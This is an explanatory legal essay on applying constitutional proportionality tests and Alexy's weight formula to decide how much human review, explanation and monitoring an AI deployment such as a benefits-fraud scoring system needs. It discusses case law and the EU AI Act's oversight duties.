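# Using legal proportionality tests to decide how much oversight an AI deployment needs

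## What a proportionality test asks, and what oversight means here

Constitutional and human rights courts use a proportionality test to decide whether a public authority may limit a right. Judges ask, in a fixed order, whether the measure pursues a legitimate aim, whether it helps to achieve that aim, whether a milder measure would work just as well, and whether the gain is worth the harm. Lawyers now ask the same questions about governments' use of artificial intelligence, and the answers might also determine how closely people should oversee a given system.

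Suppose a city benefits office wants an AI system to score housing benefit claims for likely fraud or error, so that investigators open the highest-scoring files first. The system reads claimants' bank records, addresses and family circumstances. Lawyers call this an interference with privacy, meaning an act that limits a protected right, whether or not the state can justify it. Someone has to decide what protections should come with the system. The office could send claimants reasons for their scores, and it could log and audit the scores. It could also have a caseworker read every file before a payment stops, or one file in fifty, or none. Proportionality is an obvious candidate for making that choice, since judges already use it to decide how far the state may go in limiting rights.

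### From Prussian police law to four questions

Proportionality began as a limit on the police. German jurists of the late eighteenth century reasoned that if subjects had accepted state power for the sake of the common welfare, the state could restrict their freedom only as far as that welfare required. Nobody could enforce this in court until Prussia set up a Supreme Administrative Court in 1875 (Mathews 2017, *Proportionality Review in Administrative Law*). In 1886 that court heard the case of a landowner whom the police had ordered to remove a post from the edge of his land for public safety. The judges held that lighting the post after dark would protect the public, so the police could not make him remove it. The same year they ruled against the police for closing a shop whose owner had distributed brandy without a licence, because only the brandy was unlawful. The jurist Fritz Fleiner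 later summarised the rule as "the police should not shoot at sparrows with cannons".

Both Prussian cases compare one means with another. After the Second World War the German Federal Constitutional Court, the BVerfG, extended the test to statutes and added an explicit weighing of interests. The BVerfG's *Apotheken-decision* (1958) concerned a rule that allowed a new pharmacy only if the public needed it and it would not undermine the finances of neighbouring pharmacies. The court distinguished three levels of restriction. A legislature may regulate how people practise an occupation for any sensible reason of the common good. It may also require training, within reason. To shut out people who are already qualified, it must generally show a serious and highly probable danger to an interest of paramount importance. It must start at the least restrictive level and may move to a stricter one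 only after showing that milder rules would very probably fail. The pharmacy rule was at the strictest level, and the court struck it down.

Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms (1982) allows limits on rights only if they are "demonstrably justified in a free and democratic society", and the Supreme Court of Canada interpreted that phrase in *R v Oakes* (1986). David Oakes had challenged a law that required anyone possessing a narcotic to prove they did not intend to traffic in it. The law failed the rational connection test, which requires a measure to help achieve its aim. Chief Justice Dickson thought it irrational to infer an intent to traffic from possession of a very small quantity. Mathen notes in *Rational Connections*, an article for the judgment's twenty-fifth anniversary, that almost no law has failed this test since.

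The British version comes from the UK Supreme Court's *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013). The Treasury had ordered the financial sector to stop dealing with one Iranian bank because of its alleged connection with Iran's nuclear programme. The majority found that comparable banks posed the same risk, and that singling out this one was arbitrary and disproportionate. Lord Reed dissented, but the whole court approved his restatement of *Oakes* as four questions, which UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013) sets out.

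Two European texts use the same reasoning. Article 52(1) of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights allows limits on a right only if they have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, and are necessary and proportionate. The European Convention on Human Rights allows states to restrict most rights if the restriction has a basis in law and is "necessary in a democratic society" for a legitimate aim. Menéndez González and Syrrakos (2024), in *Preserving Public Values in The Automated State*, call proportionality the dominant technique for resolving human rights conflicts, though the Strasbourg court, which enforces the Convention, separates the questions less clearly than German or Canadian judges do.

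### The legal basis and the four steps

A court checks the legal basis for a measure before it assesses proportionality. According to Department of Justice Canada's *Section 1*, a government guide to the case law, that basis can be a statute, a regulation, or a binding policy that is public and precise enough for people to regulate their conduct by it. Internal guidelines for officials do not count. A benefits office that began scoring claimants based only on a manager's memo would probably lose at this step, however good its safeguards.

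Mathews illustrates the steps of the proportionality test with a transport minister who bans most heavy trucks from highways during the day at weekends. Hauliers object that the ban limits their freedom to do business.

**Legitimate aim.** The minister must be pursuing a purpose within the office's powers. Reducing congestion and accidents easily qualifies, and few measures fail this step. The Canadian version is a little stricter. The aim must be important enough to justify limiting a right, and Canadian judges have not traditionally accepted cost savings alone.

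**Suitability.** The ban must contribute something to the aim, but it need not be the best policy available. The ban would fail this test if trucks had nothing to do with weekend jams.

**Necessity.** The court looks for a milder measure that would also work. Perhaps a ban on the most crowded stretches would clear the roads and leave hauliers most of their trade. In Imparato, Pfersmann and Giorgini Pignatiello's *The Principle of Proportionality in Asia, Europe, and North America* (2026), the German constitutional lawyer Niels Petersen gives the German court's rule that the alternative must be equally effective. Lord Reed asked, more loosely, whether a milder measure would serve "without unacceptably compromising the achievement of the objective". If the partial ban removed 95 per cent as much congestion as the full one, the minister would keep the full ban under the German rule, at least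 for now, but could lose under Lord Reed's.

**Balancing.** If no milder measure would achieve the aim, the court weighs the benefit of the ban against the harm to the hauliers. Lord Reed counted the importance of the aim only to the extent that the measure would contribute to it, so a court cannot give road safety its full weight when a ban would prevent only one minor collision a year. The German theorist Robert Alexy expresses this step as an arithmetic "weight formula", while critics doubt that judges can weigh such different things at all.

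Courts that share these steps rely on different ones. According to Petersen, laws rarely fail at necessity in Germany, and balancing is the core of the test. In Canada, according to the Department of Justice guide (current to December 2024), *R v K.R.J.* (2016) is the only case in which the Supreme Court rejected a measure at the final balancing after it had passed every other step. The burden of proof also matters. In Canada the government has to justify the limit on a balance of probabilities, with evidence of why it did not choose something less intrusive.

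### Failing a step, and deference

A measure has to pass every step, so one failure makes it unlawful. In *Bank Mellat* the court set aside the Treasury's direction and quashed the order that gave effect to it. The consequence can be narrower, though. Petersen finds that when the German court invalidates a law at the balancing step, it is usually for one of a few reasons. Sometimes the restriction can stand if the state compensates the people it burdens, or if the legislature adds exceptions for a small group that the rule hits especially hard. In other cases the law fails because its effect is doubtful or the scheme contradicts itself. A court can therefore object to how the state does something without forbidding the state from doing it, which is why the test looks useful for setting safeguards.

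Judges also defer, which means that they accept, within limits, the judgment of the legislature or official who made the measure, usually on whether alternatives would have worked. One reason, as the American justice Harry Blackmun remarked, is that a judge can nearly always imagine a slightly milder measure. Lord Reed added that this is especially easy for a judge who knows little of the practicalities and cares little about cost. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg calls this deference the margin of appreciation. In its *Handyside case* (1976), which arose from a British obscenity prosecution over a book for schoolchildren, the court accepted that national authorities were better placed than an international judge to say what the protection of morals required.

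How much deference a court gives can decide the case. The judges in *Bank Mellat* agreed on the four questions and still split five to four, because the minority allowed the Treasury a wide margin. Canadian courts defer more on complex social policy, where the evidence conflicts and many interests compete, and less in criminal law, where the state is the individual's direct opponent. A system that looks for fraud among benefit claimants has features of both. Courts can also defer without saying so. Mathews reports the legal scholar Cora Chan's list of ways British judges have softened the test, which include skipping steps and intervening only when a measure is manifestly disproportionate.

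### Explanation, monitoring and human review

A safeguard is any legal, organisational or technical rule that limits the harm an interference can do, such as a deletion date or an access control. Oversight, as used here, covers three other safeguards.

Explanation is information that lets an affected person, or someone reviewing the case, understand an output and contest it. In the benefits office, it might be a letter telling a claimant that the system flagged her file because she and her landlord reported different rents, and how to correct the record. Some duties of this kind do not depend on proportionality. Bank Mellat also won, by six to three, on the separate ground that the Treasury gave it no notice and no chance to respond. The majority based this ruling on ordinary fairness to a party whom the state has specifically targeted, and did not need to weigh the bank's interest against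 national security.

Monitoring means logging, auditing and testing a system while it is in use. The office could store every score and have staff recheck a random sample of files each quarter, including those with low scores, to see whether the system errs more often for some groups than for others. Menéndez González and Syrrakos think monitoring after deployment seems necessary because the technology and its surroundings change so fast. The Canadian guide advises governments that they may also need continued monitoring as evidence of the good and harm a law has actually done. Monitoring also intrudes on claimants' privacy, since a full log of scores is one more store of data about them.

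Human review means that a person checks an output or action, before or after it takes effect, and has the power to change it. A caseworker who reads the flagged file before a payment stops is doing human review only if they can overrule the score. The German court dealt with a similar problem in 2019, in a case that didn't involve AI. It partly struck down a law that cut the benefits of people who refused reasonable job offers, in part because officials had no discretion to spare someone even where the cut would plainly achieve nothing.

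All of this was weak when Britain's Home Office relied on an American test provider's voice-recognition technology to identify people who had cheated in English language tests. Menéndez González and Syrrakos write that the Home Office never directly examined whether the technology was suitable or its findings valid, and that it mistakenly deported thousands of people as a result.

### Testing the deployment, or testing the oversight duty

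"Is this much oversight proportionate?" can mean two different things, and the answers need not agree.

If a claimant challenges the scoring system itself, the right at stake is her privacy, the measure is the system together with its safeguards, and the office has to justify that measure. The court treats oversight as a fact about the measure. The option of having a caseworker review the case before any payment stops may show that a milder version of the system was available, or the review may reduce the harm that the court weighs. If the system would be unlawful without that review but lawful with it, the court has found a minimum level of oversight.

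Now suppose a legislature orders every deployer, meaning any public body or company that uses an AI system under its own authority, to have a person check every output, and an insurance company objects. The right at stake is the company's freedom to run a business, the measure is the duty to check, and the aim is to protect the people whom the system scores. The milder alternative is now less oversight, perhaps a check on one file in fifty. EU judges already review burdens on business in this way. In *Fedesa* (1990), a dispute over the right to sell hormones for farming, the European Court of Justice held that where several measures would be appropriate, the authorities must choose the least onerous. Applied to oversight, that rule sets a maximum on how much the legislature can require.

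Money counts differently in the two cases. An office that defends its scoring system by saying that caseworkers are expensive has a weak argument, at least in Canada, where cost alone rarely justifies limiting a right. The insurer's main complaint is the expense of oversight, but that might not get far either. On the ladder from the pharmacies judgment, a duty to keep logs or staff a review desk looks like a rule about how to carry on a business, which belongs on the lowest rung, where sensible reasons are enough unless the burden is excessive. A public office challenging such a duty is in a weaker position still, because it does not normally hold fundamental rights against the state. It would have to rely on proportionality as a general principle of administrative or EU law, which can apply even where no constitutional right is involved.

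If nobody can show that caseworkers catch the system's mistakes, the office cannot use their review to justify the scoring, and the legislature has a harder time justifying a duty to provide that review. The legislature still has the easier task, since suitability requires little and judges tend to defer on it.

The range between the minimum and the maximum may be wide. A check on one file in ten could be enough to make the scoring lawful, while a law that required a check on every file might still survive the insurer's challenge. An official who says that full human review would be "disproportionate" may mean that claimants are safe without it or that the office cannot afford it. It matters which, because the first claim needs evidence about errors and the harm they do, while the second needs evidence about the office's budget.

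## The case for setting oversight by proportionality

Supporters of the proportionality test would ask that official which of the two claims she is making and what evidence she has for it. Much of their case is that a public body required to work through the four questions has to give reasons at each one, and can't just announce that its oversight is adequate.

### Reasons, context and harm

If the law had required Home Office officials to answer the suitability question in writing before relying on voice recognition, they would have had to either find out whether the technology worked or leave the answer blank.

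In *How the EU Can Achieve Legally Trustworthy AI*, Smuha, Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues (2021) made a similar point about the first draft of the EU's AI Act, which sorts AI systems by risk and sets duties for the riskier ones. They noted that European law ordinarily requires whoever wants to limit a fundamental right to justify the limit before a court or similar independent body. They argued that the draft fell well short of this because it left AI providers to assess their own systems, as if protecting rights were a branch of product safety. They also objected that the draft treated rights as ordinary interests to trade against innovation, when a right should start with a strong presumption in its favour.

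*Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) argues that a duty to reduce risk "as far as possible", which the draft also contained, is worse for trust than proportionality, although it sounds stricter. Nobody can say when a company has done everything possible, and every company has to stop somewhere, so the duty tempts companies to fudge the stopping point without a principled justification. A standard of reasonableness obliges them to set out the costs and benefits of going further, where others can examine them.

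The test also adapts to the setting. Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, argued that the right amount of explanation depends on who will read it and what harm it should address. The driver of a semi-autonomous car needs to know that the car has not recognised the cyclist ahead, so she can brake. Engineers investigating a crash need a detailed record of every step. In the benefits office, a claimant needs a short letter and an auditor needs the logs. A rule that prescribed one explanation for every system would not meet both needs.

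Finally, the test ties oversight to the harm at stake. Suppose the office used the same scores to decide which claimants should get a leaflet about benefits they had not claimed. A wrong score would waste postage. When the office uses the scores to send investigators to people's homes, a mistake does much more harm, and the office should have to do more to prevent it. A checklist based on the technology would require the same oversight for both uses.

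### Where oversight enters the test

Human review can reduce the harm that a court weighs at the balancing step. An explanation can too, because a visit is easier to bear if the claimant knows why the investigator is coming. Judges reviewing state surveillance have reasoned about safeguards in much the same way.

Oversight can also be the milder alternative that makes a measure fail the necessity step. *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality* (Alexy, 2014) describes a German ban on puffed-rice Easter rabbits and Santa Clauses, imposed because shoppers might mistake them for chocolate. The Federal Constitutional Court struck down the ban because a label would protect shoppers just as well. A claimant could similarly argue that a caseworker's check is a milder alternative, and the office would then have to show that the check gets in the way of catching fraud.

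A duty of oversight is a burden, and whoever imposes it has to justify it. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock et al., 2026), published in *Science*, examines how much testing regulators may demand from the companies that build the most advanced general-purpose models. Several contributors work at the European AI Office but wrote in a personal capacity. EU law already requires regulators to act proportionately, so the question in the EU is how to apply the test to oversight duties.

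A claimant's challenge sets the minimum oversight, and an insurer's challenge sets the maximum. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) finds that the AI Act as adopted contains a weighing for each limit. One weighs the harm a system may do against the purpose it serves, to determine the risk it would pose if unregulated. The other weighs the risk a rule would remove against the rule's cost to providers, deployers and regulators. The same technology can be treated differently depending on its purpose. For example, the Act bans emotion recognition at work except for medical or safety reasons.

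If the floor were higher than the ceiling, a system would need more oversight to be lawful than any legislature could reasonably order a company to provide. The sensible response would be to switch the system off, since nobody is obliged to deploy it.

*Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights* reports a long-standing complaint that proportionality turns constitutional judges into "judge-kings" who take over from parliament. This is why the room between floor and ceiling matters to supporters. If the test fixes only those limits, parliament still chooses within them.

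### The weight formula

Alexy designed his weight formula to make the balancing step precise enough to check. In its full form, which Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, sets out, it is a fraction:

Weight of the right = (I × W × R for the right) ÷ (I × W × R for the aim)

I, for intensity, is how badly the measure interferes with the right, or how badly the aim would suffer if the state dropped the measure. A light effect scores 1, a moderate one 2 and a serious one 4. W, for abstract weight, is how much the right or the aim matters in general, apart from the case. Life has a higher abstract weight than the general freedom to do as one likes, but often the two sides have equal abstract weights and W cancels out. R is the reliability of the evidence for each side's claims. Reliable evidence scores 1, plausible evidence 1/2, and a claim that is merely not evidently false 1/4.

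If the result is above 1, the right outweighs the aim and the measure is disproportionate. If it is below 1, the aim outweighs the right. If it is exactly 1, the two are in stalemate and, according to Alexy, the state may choose whether to take the measure.

Alexy's examples come from Germany's constitutional court. Health warnings on cigarette packets interfere lightly with a tobacco company's freedom to do business, while the health risks are serious, so the fraction is 1/4 and the warnings stand. A harder case involved the satirical magazine *Titanic*, which called a paraplegic army reserve officer a "born murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple". A lower court awarded him 12,000 marks, which the constitutional court regarded as a serious interference with free expression (4). It thought the first insult, one of a run of silly jokes about people's names, did moderate harm at most (2),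 so the magazine won on that point at 4/2. The second insult was humiliating and did serious harm (4), so the result was a stalemate at 4/4 and the court let that part of the ruling stand.

The grades double at each step because Alexy thinks a right's resistance should grow faster than the intrusion on it. He illustrates this on a finer scale of nine grades with life imprisonment for dropping a cigar stub in the street, which pairs the gravest interference with the most trivial reason. If the grades ran from 1 to 9 and the court subtracted one from the other, freedom would outweigh the reason for the punishment by 8. With grades that double from 1 to 256, and with division, the ratio is 256 to 1.

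When the German court upheld the criminal ban on cannabis, it accepted that the legislature's evidence was uncertain and called it "maintainable", which gives it a reliability of 1/2. Even if the dangers of cannabis were serious, they would then count as 4 × 1/2, or 2. The ban's effect on personal freedom was certain, so a serious intrusion would have counted as the full 4. Alexy concludes that the court must have regarded the intrusion as moderate at most. More generally, when abstract weights are equal and the evidence for a measure is only plausible, no aim, however grave, can justify an intrusion that is both serious and certain. A deployer who cannot show that its system works therefore has to keep the intrusion moderate or light, and oversight is one of the few ways to do that.

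Each of Alexy's numbers stands for a statement, such as "this interference with free expression is serious", which somebody has to defend with arguments. He doesn't claim that courts do arithmetic. To the objection that damages and insults are too different to compare, he replies that judges compare how much each matters under the constitution, and that sharing a constitution makes this possible. *Alexy and the German Model of Proportionality* finds the theory only partly accurate as a description of what German judges do, and a poor fit for the decisions in which the court strikes a statute down. The theory can still serve as a template. Gorzoni, in *Structuring balancing within rational standards*, applies it to a case on the screening of personal data, which is close to what the benefits office wants to do.

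### An invented benefits office

In an invented example, a benefits office scores 100,000 claimants a year and flags 2,000 of them for a home visit. Of those flags, 1,500 are wrong, so three in four visits disturb someone who has nothing to correct.

The office could monitor the system by having auditors recheck 600 flags, at half an hour each. They would find some of the patterns that mislead the system, and correcting these would prevent 300 wrong visits. Or the office could introduce human review, with a caseworker reading all 2,000 flags before any visit. That takes 1,000 hours, a little over half a full-time job, and prevents 750 wrong visits. This assumes for now that the caseworker cancels no visit that should have gone ahead. The office could also write to each claimant before the visit, explain the flag, and invite a correction.

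Applying the formula here assumes that privacy and fraud prevention have equal abstract weight and that the evidence on both sides is reliable. The benefit of the scoring is moderate (2), since 500 real cases are worth finding but the office has other ways to look for fraud. An unannounced home inspection based on a score that nobody has read is a serious intrusion (4). Audits reduce the number of such visits, but each is as bad as before, so the grade stays at 4. Full review prevents half the wrong visits, and someone with the power to stop the rest has looked at each one, so the intrusion falls to moderate (2). Adding notice and an explanation makes it light.

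| Oversight | Staff hours | Wrong visits left | Intrusion ÷ benefit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,500 | 4/2 | 2: privacy prevails |
| Audits of 600 flags | 300 | 1,200 | 4/2 | 2: privacy prevails |
| Caseworker reads every flag | 1,000 | 750 | 2/2 | 1: stalemate |
| Full review, notice and explanation | 1,000 plus letters | 750 or fewer | 1/2 | 1/2: scoring prevails |

Full review is the minimum level of oversight. At that level the office may run the system or drop it, and adding the letters would put its oversight somewhat above the minimum.

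Weaker evidence of benefit raises the minimum oversight required. If the office can only say that its flags plausibly catch more fraud than tip-offs and random checks would, the benefit counts as 2 × 1/2, or 1. Full review alone then gives a ratio of 2/1 and is no longer enough. The office needs both review and letters to reach even a stalemate.

An office that had never counted its wrong visits might say that the harm was only plausible too, and halve the top of the fraction. With no oversight at all, the result would be 4 × 1/2 over 2, which is 1, and the system would pass only because the office lacked data. The burden of proof has to prevent this. If the office must justify the interference, as Smuha and colleagues insist, then missing data about errors should count against it. Audits also matter for this reason, because without them nobody could have filled in the third column of the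 table, even though they don't change the fourth.

Audits appear worthless there because the scale is too coarse to reflect that they spare three hundred households a pointless inspection. Alexy's nine-grade scale would register the change. If the audits reduced the intrusion from "moderately serious" (128) to "less serious" (64), against a benefit in the middle of the moderate range (16), the result would fall from 8 to 4, though audits alone would still not make the scoring lawful. Alexy warns that as scales get finer, people soon can't say what the grades mean. Two officials might also choose different grades for the same case.

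The necessity step comes before balancing, and its result can depend on the assumption that the caseworker is perfect. Suppose instead that she mistakenly cancels 50 of the 500 justified visits, so scoring with her review catches slightly less fraud than scoring without it. The German rule requires an alternative to be equally effective, so the office passes the necessity step and the argument moves on to balancing in the table. Under Lord Reed's looser version, a court could find that missing one case in ten doesn't unacceptably compromise the aim, and rule against unreviewed scoring at the necessity step.

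The same fraction can also set an upper limit on oversight. Suppose a law requires a private insurer with identical figures to have a person read every flag. The numerator is now the burden on the insurer's freedom to run its business, and the denominator is what customers would lose without the duty. For a large company, 1,000 hours a year is a light burden (1), and the customers' loss might be moderate (2). The result is 1/2, so the duty is proportionate. Now suppose the law also requires a second reader for every flag, who catches only a handful of mistakes that the first one missed. The extra protection is slight (1), and the extra hours may be a moderate burden for a small firm (2). The result is 2/1, so the second-reader requirement is disproportionate unless the court defers to the legislature's judgment that it is worthwhile.

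### What one more safeguard is worth

American courts put the question differently when someone complains of too little procedure. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 the state agency that monitored his condition wrote to him that he seemed to have recovered, gave its reasons, and invited him to send more evidence. After considering his reply, it decided to end the payments. He could have a full hearing only afterwards, and the wait was more than a year. He argued that the Constitution entitled him to a hearing before the payments stopped, a right the Court had given welfare recipients in 1970.

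The justices looked at three factors. The first was the private interest at stake. The second was the risk that the existing procedure would lead to a mistake, together with the probable value of any additional safeguard. The third was the government's interest, including the money and staff time the safeguard would take.

Eldridge lost, by six votes to two. The majority thought that a disabled worker would usually be less desperate than a welfare recipient, because disability benefits did not depend on need and he would get back pay if he won. It also thought that disability decisions relied mostly on doctors' reports, which a hearing would do little to clarify. The court said cost was not decisive, but that at some point a safeguard costs more than it is worth, and the money may come from funds for other deserving claimants. Justice Brennan, in dissent, called the claim of limited hardship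 speculative. He pointed out that Eldridge's home had gone to foreclosure, the family had lost its furniture, and he, his wife and their children were sleeping in one bed.

To apply these factors to the invented office, take the private interest first. A wrong home visit is over sooner than a year without income, but no back payment can undo it. (American due process protects "liberty" and "property", so a real court might first ask whether a visit deprives anyone of either. Stopped payments would raise no such doubt.)

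The risk of a mistake depends on which group one counts. The system is wrong about 75 per cent of the people it flags and 1.5 per cent of all claimants. The parties in Eldridge's case also disputed which rate to use, with reversal rates ranging from 58.6 per cent of certain appealed decisions to 3.3 per cent overall. The court thought the high figure was misleading because it covered only people who had appealed, and said one must also consider the error rate for all denials of benefits. For the office, the equivalent group is everyone the system flags, which suggests using the 75 per cent figure.

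Each safeguard can then be judged by how much staff time it takes to prevent one wrong visit. Audits take an hour. Replacing the audits with full review takes 700 more hours and prevents 450 more wrong visits, or one for roughly every 93 minutes. Compared with no oversight, full review takes 80 minutes for each wrong visit it prevents. If a visit with travel takes longer than that, full review saves more staff time than it uses, and the office has no financial argument against it.

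The two methods give different results for the audits. On Alexy's three grades, audits achieve nothing for the claimants. An American court would count an hour saved for each of the 300 households spared, and might judge audits the best value of the available safeguards. It might require nothing more if it thought the next safeguard cost too much, since the justices in Eldridge's case gave substantial weight to the good-faith judgment of the officials who run a programme. Under Alexy's formula, the office couldn't stop at audits, however cheap they were.

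American due process law protects notice and explanation more strongly than the proportionality formula does. In Mathews v. Eldridge, the Supreme Court called notice of the case against a person, with a chance to answer it, the essence of due process, and relied on the fact that Eldridge had already had both. Under the formula, letters giving notice and explanation are only one way to lower the grade for intrusion, so an office could in principle omit them if it reduced the intrusion some other way.

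A larger difference is that Eldridge covers only procedure. A judge who follows it can add a hearing or a reviewer, but does not ask whether the office should be scoring claimants at all. Proportionality covers both issues, so a court can find that no amount of review would justify using a system that doesn't work.

### Grading AI systems by their risk

In *AI Risk Assessment*, Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024) built the formula into a method for the AI Act, then still a draft. They objected that the draft set a system's risk category mostly by its field of use, such as policing or public benefits, regardless of the circumstances. They proposed describing a concrete scenario and then grading its risk.

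The method for describing the scenario comes from climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change breaks risk down into hazard, exposure and vulnerability, and later researchers added response, meaning the measures that already reduce the risk. For the benefits office, the hazards might include biased data and a model that nobody can interpret. The claimants' privacy is exposed. Poverty, illness and old age make them vulnerable, and can compound one another. The caseworker's review is a response. An assessor who used this list could hardly have treated Eldridge as an average disabled worker with other resources to fall back on.

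Novelli and colleagues then apply a simpler version of Alexy's fraction, without the reliability figures, to the regulator's choice of risk category. The numerator is how much a category, with all its duties, hampers the AI system's purpose. Minimal risk scores 1, limited risk 2, high risk 4, and unacceptable risk, which means a ban, 16. The denominator is the importance of the value the system endangers, also scored 1, 2, 4 or 16. They suggest that the result should lie between 1 and 4. Outside that range, the duties are too soft or too strict, and the system belongs in another category.

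Suppose the claimants' privacy scores 4 when nobody reviews the flags. With equal abstract weights, the high-risk category gives 4/4 and fits, while the limited-risk category gives 2/4 and is too lenient. If the office already has full review in place, the importance of further protection might fall to 2. High risk then gives 4/2 and limited risk 2/2. Both are within the range, so a regulator could accept either, which gives the office a chance of lighter duties.

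Alexy treats any result above 1 as a disproportionate burden, but Novelli and colleagues would allow results up to 4. They take this tolerance from a rule of British safety law known as ALARP, under which risks must be "as low as reasonably practicable". An operator has to keep reducing a risk until the cost is grossly out of proportion to the gain, so it may have to spend more on safety than the gain is worth, up to that limit. Novelli and colleagues don't really explain why their limit should be 4, beyond calling it reasonable on the numbers they chose, and one of their worked examples uses an importance of 8, which is missing from their scale. They present the numbers as an aid to clarity and concede that nobody can fix binding values for fundamental rights in advance.

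They see three uses for the method. The European Commission could use it to write detailed rules, which they consider the least practicable of the three. Deployers could use it to contest a high-risk label or to run their own risk management. They admit that such a detailed assessment may deter investment at first and lead to uneven enforcement between countries, but they expect the benefits of better-fitting duties to outweigh these drawbacks in time. The paper has already led to a project, AI4People's *The AI Act Mitigation Initiative*, which helps deployers reassess the risk level of their systems and mentions reduced regulatory burdens as a possible result.

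Gasiola and colleagues worry that people with an interest in a low risk grade will do the grading and adjust whatever the method measures, which they call "risk hacking". The Act as adopted lets companies argue that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk in their particular case, and the Commission has published no method for calculating risk. Gasiola and colleagues also argue that severity should come first. The office would then decide how bad a wrongful home visit is before considering how few of its claimants receive one. Putting severity first would still not replace the independent judge whom Smuha and colleagues wanted.

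### Grading the burden of oversight

Other proposals start from the cost of the safeguards. Beaudouin and colleagues identified seven kinds of cost that come with explaining an AI system's output, and held that an explanation is socially useful only when its total benefits exceed those costs. Even a log costs money to create and store. This standard is harder for a safeguard to meet than a test based on rights. A claimant's letter would have to produce social benefits greater than its costs, whereas under the weight formula the office may need the letter simply to make its scoring lawful.

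Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, leans the other way and interprets the final Act using the ALARP principle ("as low as reasonably practicable"). Under it, a safeguard is appropriate unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes, and the acceptable remaining risk shrinks as the technology improves. A level of bias that nobody knew how to remove last year may be unacceptable once a remedy is available. The minimum standard would then rise over time without any change in the law, and an office that never updated its oversight would eventually fall below it.

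Mougan and colleagues break the burden down in the most detail. They consider the tests that providers of advanced models must run for large-scale risks under duties that took effect in August 2025. A test is suitable if it gives the regulator enough information about the risk in question. To judge this, they look for realistic conditions, sensitivity to real changes in performance, a clear link to the specific risk, and sound measurement. A test is necessary if no other test is at least as informative and less burdensome, where burden includes both cost and intrusion on the provider's business. At the balancing step, the regulator asks whether the burden is clearly excessive for what the test reveals, given how dangerous the model seems and how large the provider is.

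They plot the options on a graph of burden against effectiveness. The tests worth considering lie along its edge, where nobody can get more information without a heavier burden. The benefits office's options can be plotted the same way. Audits (300 hours, 300 wrong visits prevented) and full review (1,000 hours, 750 prevented) both lie on the edge. A scheme that took 500 hours and prevented 250 wrong visits would not, because audits prevent more in less time, and a legislature that insisted on it would fail at the necessity step. Necessity rules out such wasteful schemes, but it cannot decide between audits and full review, so the question of how much oversight to require is left to balancing.

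For that choice, Mougan and colleagues suggest starting with a cheap test and moving to a more demanding one only if the result is worrying or unclear. Their example is the risk that a criminal might use a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval is a cheap test that points the model to the suspect lines of code. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed without it, though a pass is only weak evidence that the model could succeed unaided. BountyBench is more realistic and costs more to set up, and CyberGym covers the most vulnerabilities and seems to be the most expensive. Each can be necessary at its own level of effectiveness. A benefits office could do the same with its flags, checking a small sample first and going on to full review if most of the sample was wrong.

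How much burden a given amount of information justifies is still an open question. Mougan and colleagues say that nobody yet has good measures of either the information or the burden, and that the regulator will have to make a "scientifically grounded normative judgment".

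## Two cases against case-by-case weighing

Many lawyers would rather not leave that judgment to whoever assesses a system. Some want lawmakers to sort uses of AI into classes in advance and fix the oversight duties for each class. Others object to the weighing itself, at least for certain rights, and would object just as much if parliament did it. The two groups often support the same bans, but for different reasons, and different evidence would change their minds.

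### The AI Act's categories

The EU's AI Act is the best-known attempt to set oversight by category. Article 5 bans a short list of practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour and then treating them badly in unrelated settings. The next category, high-risk, covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates and AI in listed fields such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings. The Act places light duties or none on most other systems. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025), the European Commission expected 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems on the EU market to be high-risk.

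The invented benefits office's system would very probably be high-risk, because the list includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to reduce or reclaim them. The provider, the company that develops the system, can't rely on the exception for listed systems that pose no significant risk, because the exception excludes systems that profile people, as this one does. Four articles then govern the oversight.

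Under Article 13, the provider must make the system transparent enough for the office to interpret its scores and supply instructions that cover its accuracy and limits. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, override it, stop it safely, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine suggests.

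Article 26 requires the office, as deployer, to assign oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training and authority, to monitor the system, and to keep its logs for at least six months. Under Article 86, if the office makes a decision based on the system's output that significantly and adversely affects the claimant, she can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Stopping her payments would plainly count, but it is harder to say whether a home visit would.

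The duties in Articles 13, 14 and 26 don't bind the office yet. They were due to apply to stand-alone systems like this one from 2 August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days before the deadline and moved the date for stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. For high-risk AI inside products, the new date is 2 August 2028. Both delays are meant to give companies the technical standards before the duties begin, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The existing bans and the duties on general-purpose models continue as before, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*.

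### Weighing inside the categories

The Act keeps proportionality. The high-risk category settles that there must be oversight, but somebody has to work out how much, because Article 14(3) requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". If the office used its scores only to choose who receives a leaflet, the system would probably still be high-risk, but its oversight could be lighter than for home visits.

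Article 14(3) leaves the first assessment to the provider, a company with a product to sell. The provider identifies which oversight measures to build into the system and which the deployer should carry out, and an authority may review that assessment later. Smuha and colleagues, by contrast, wanted an independent judge to check whether a limit on rights was justified.

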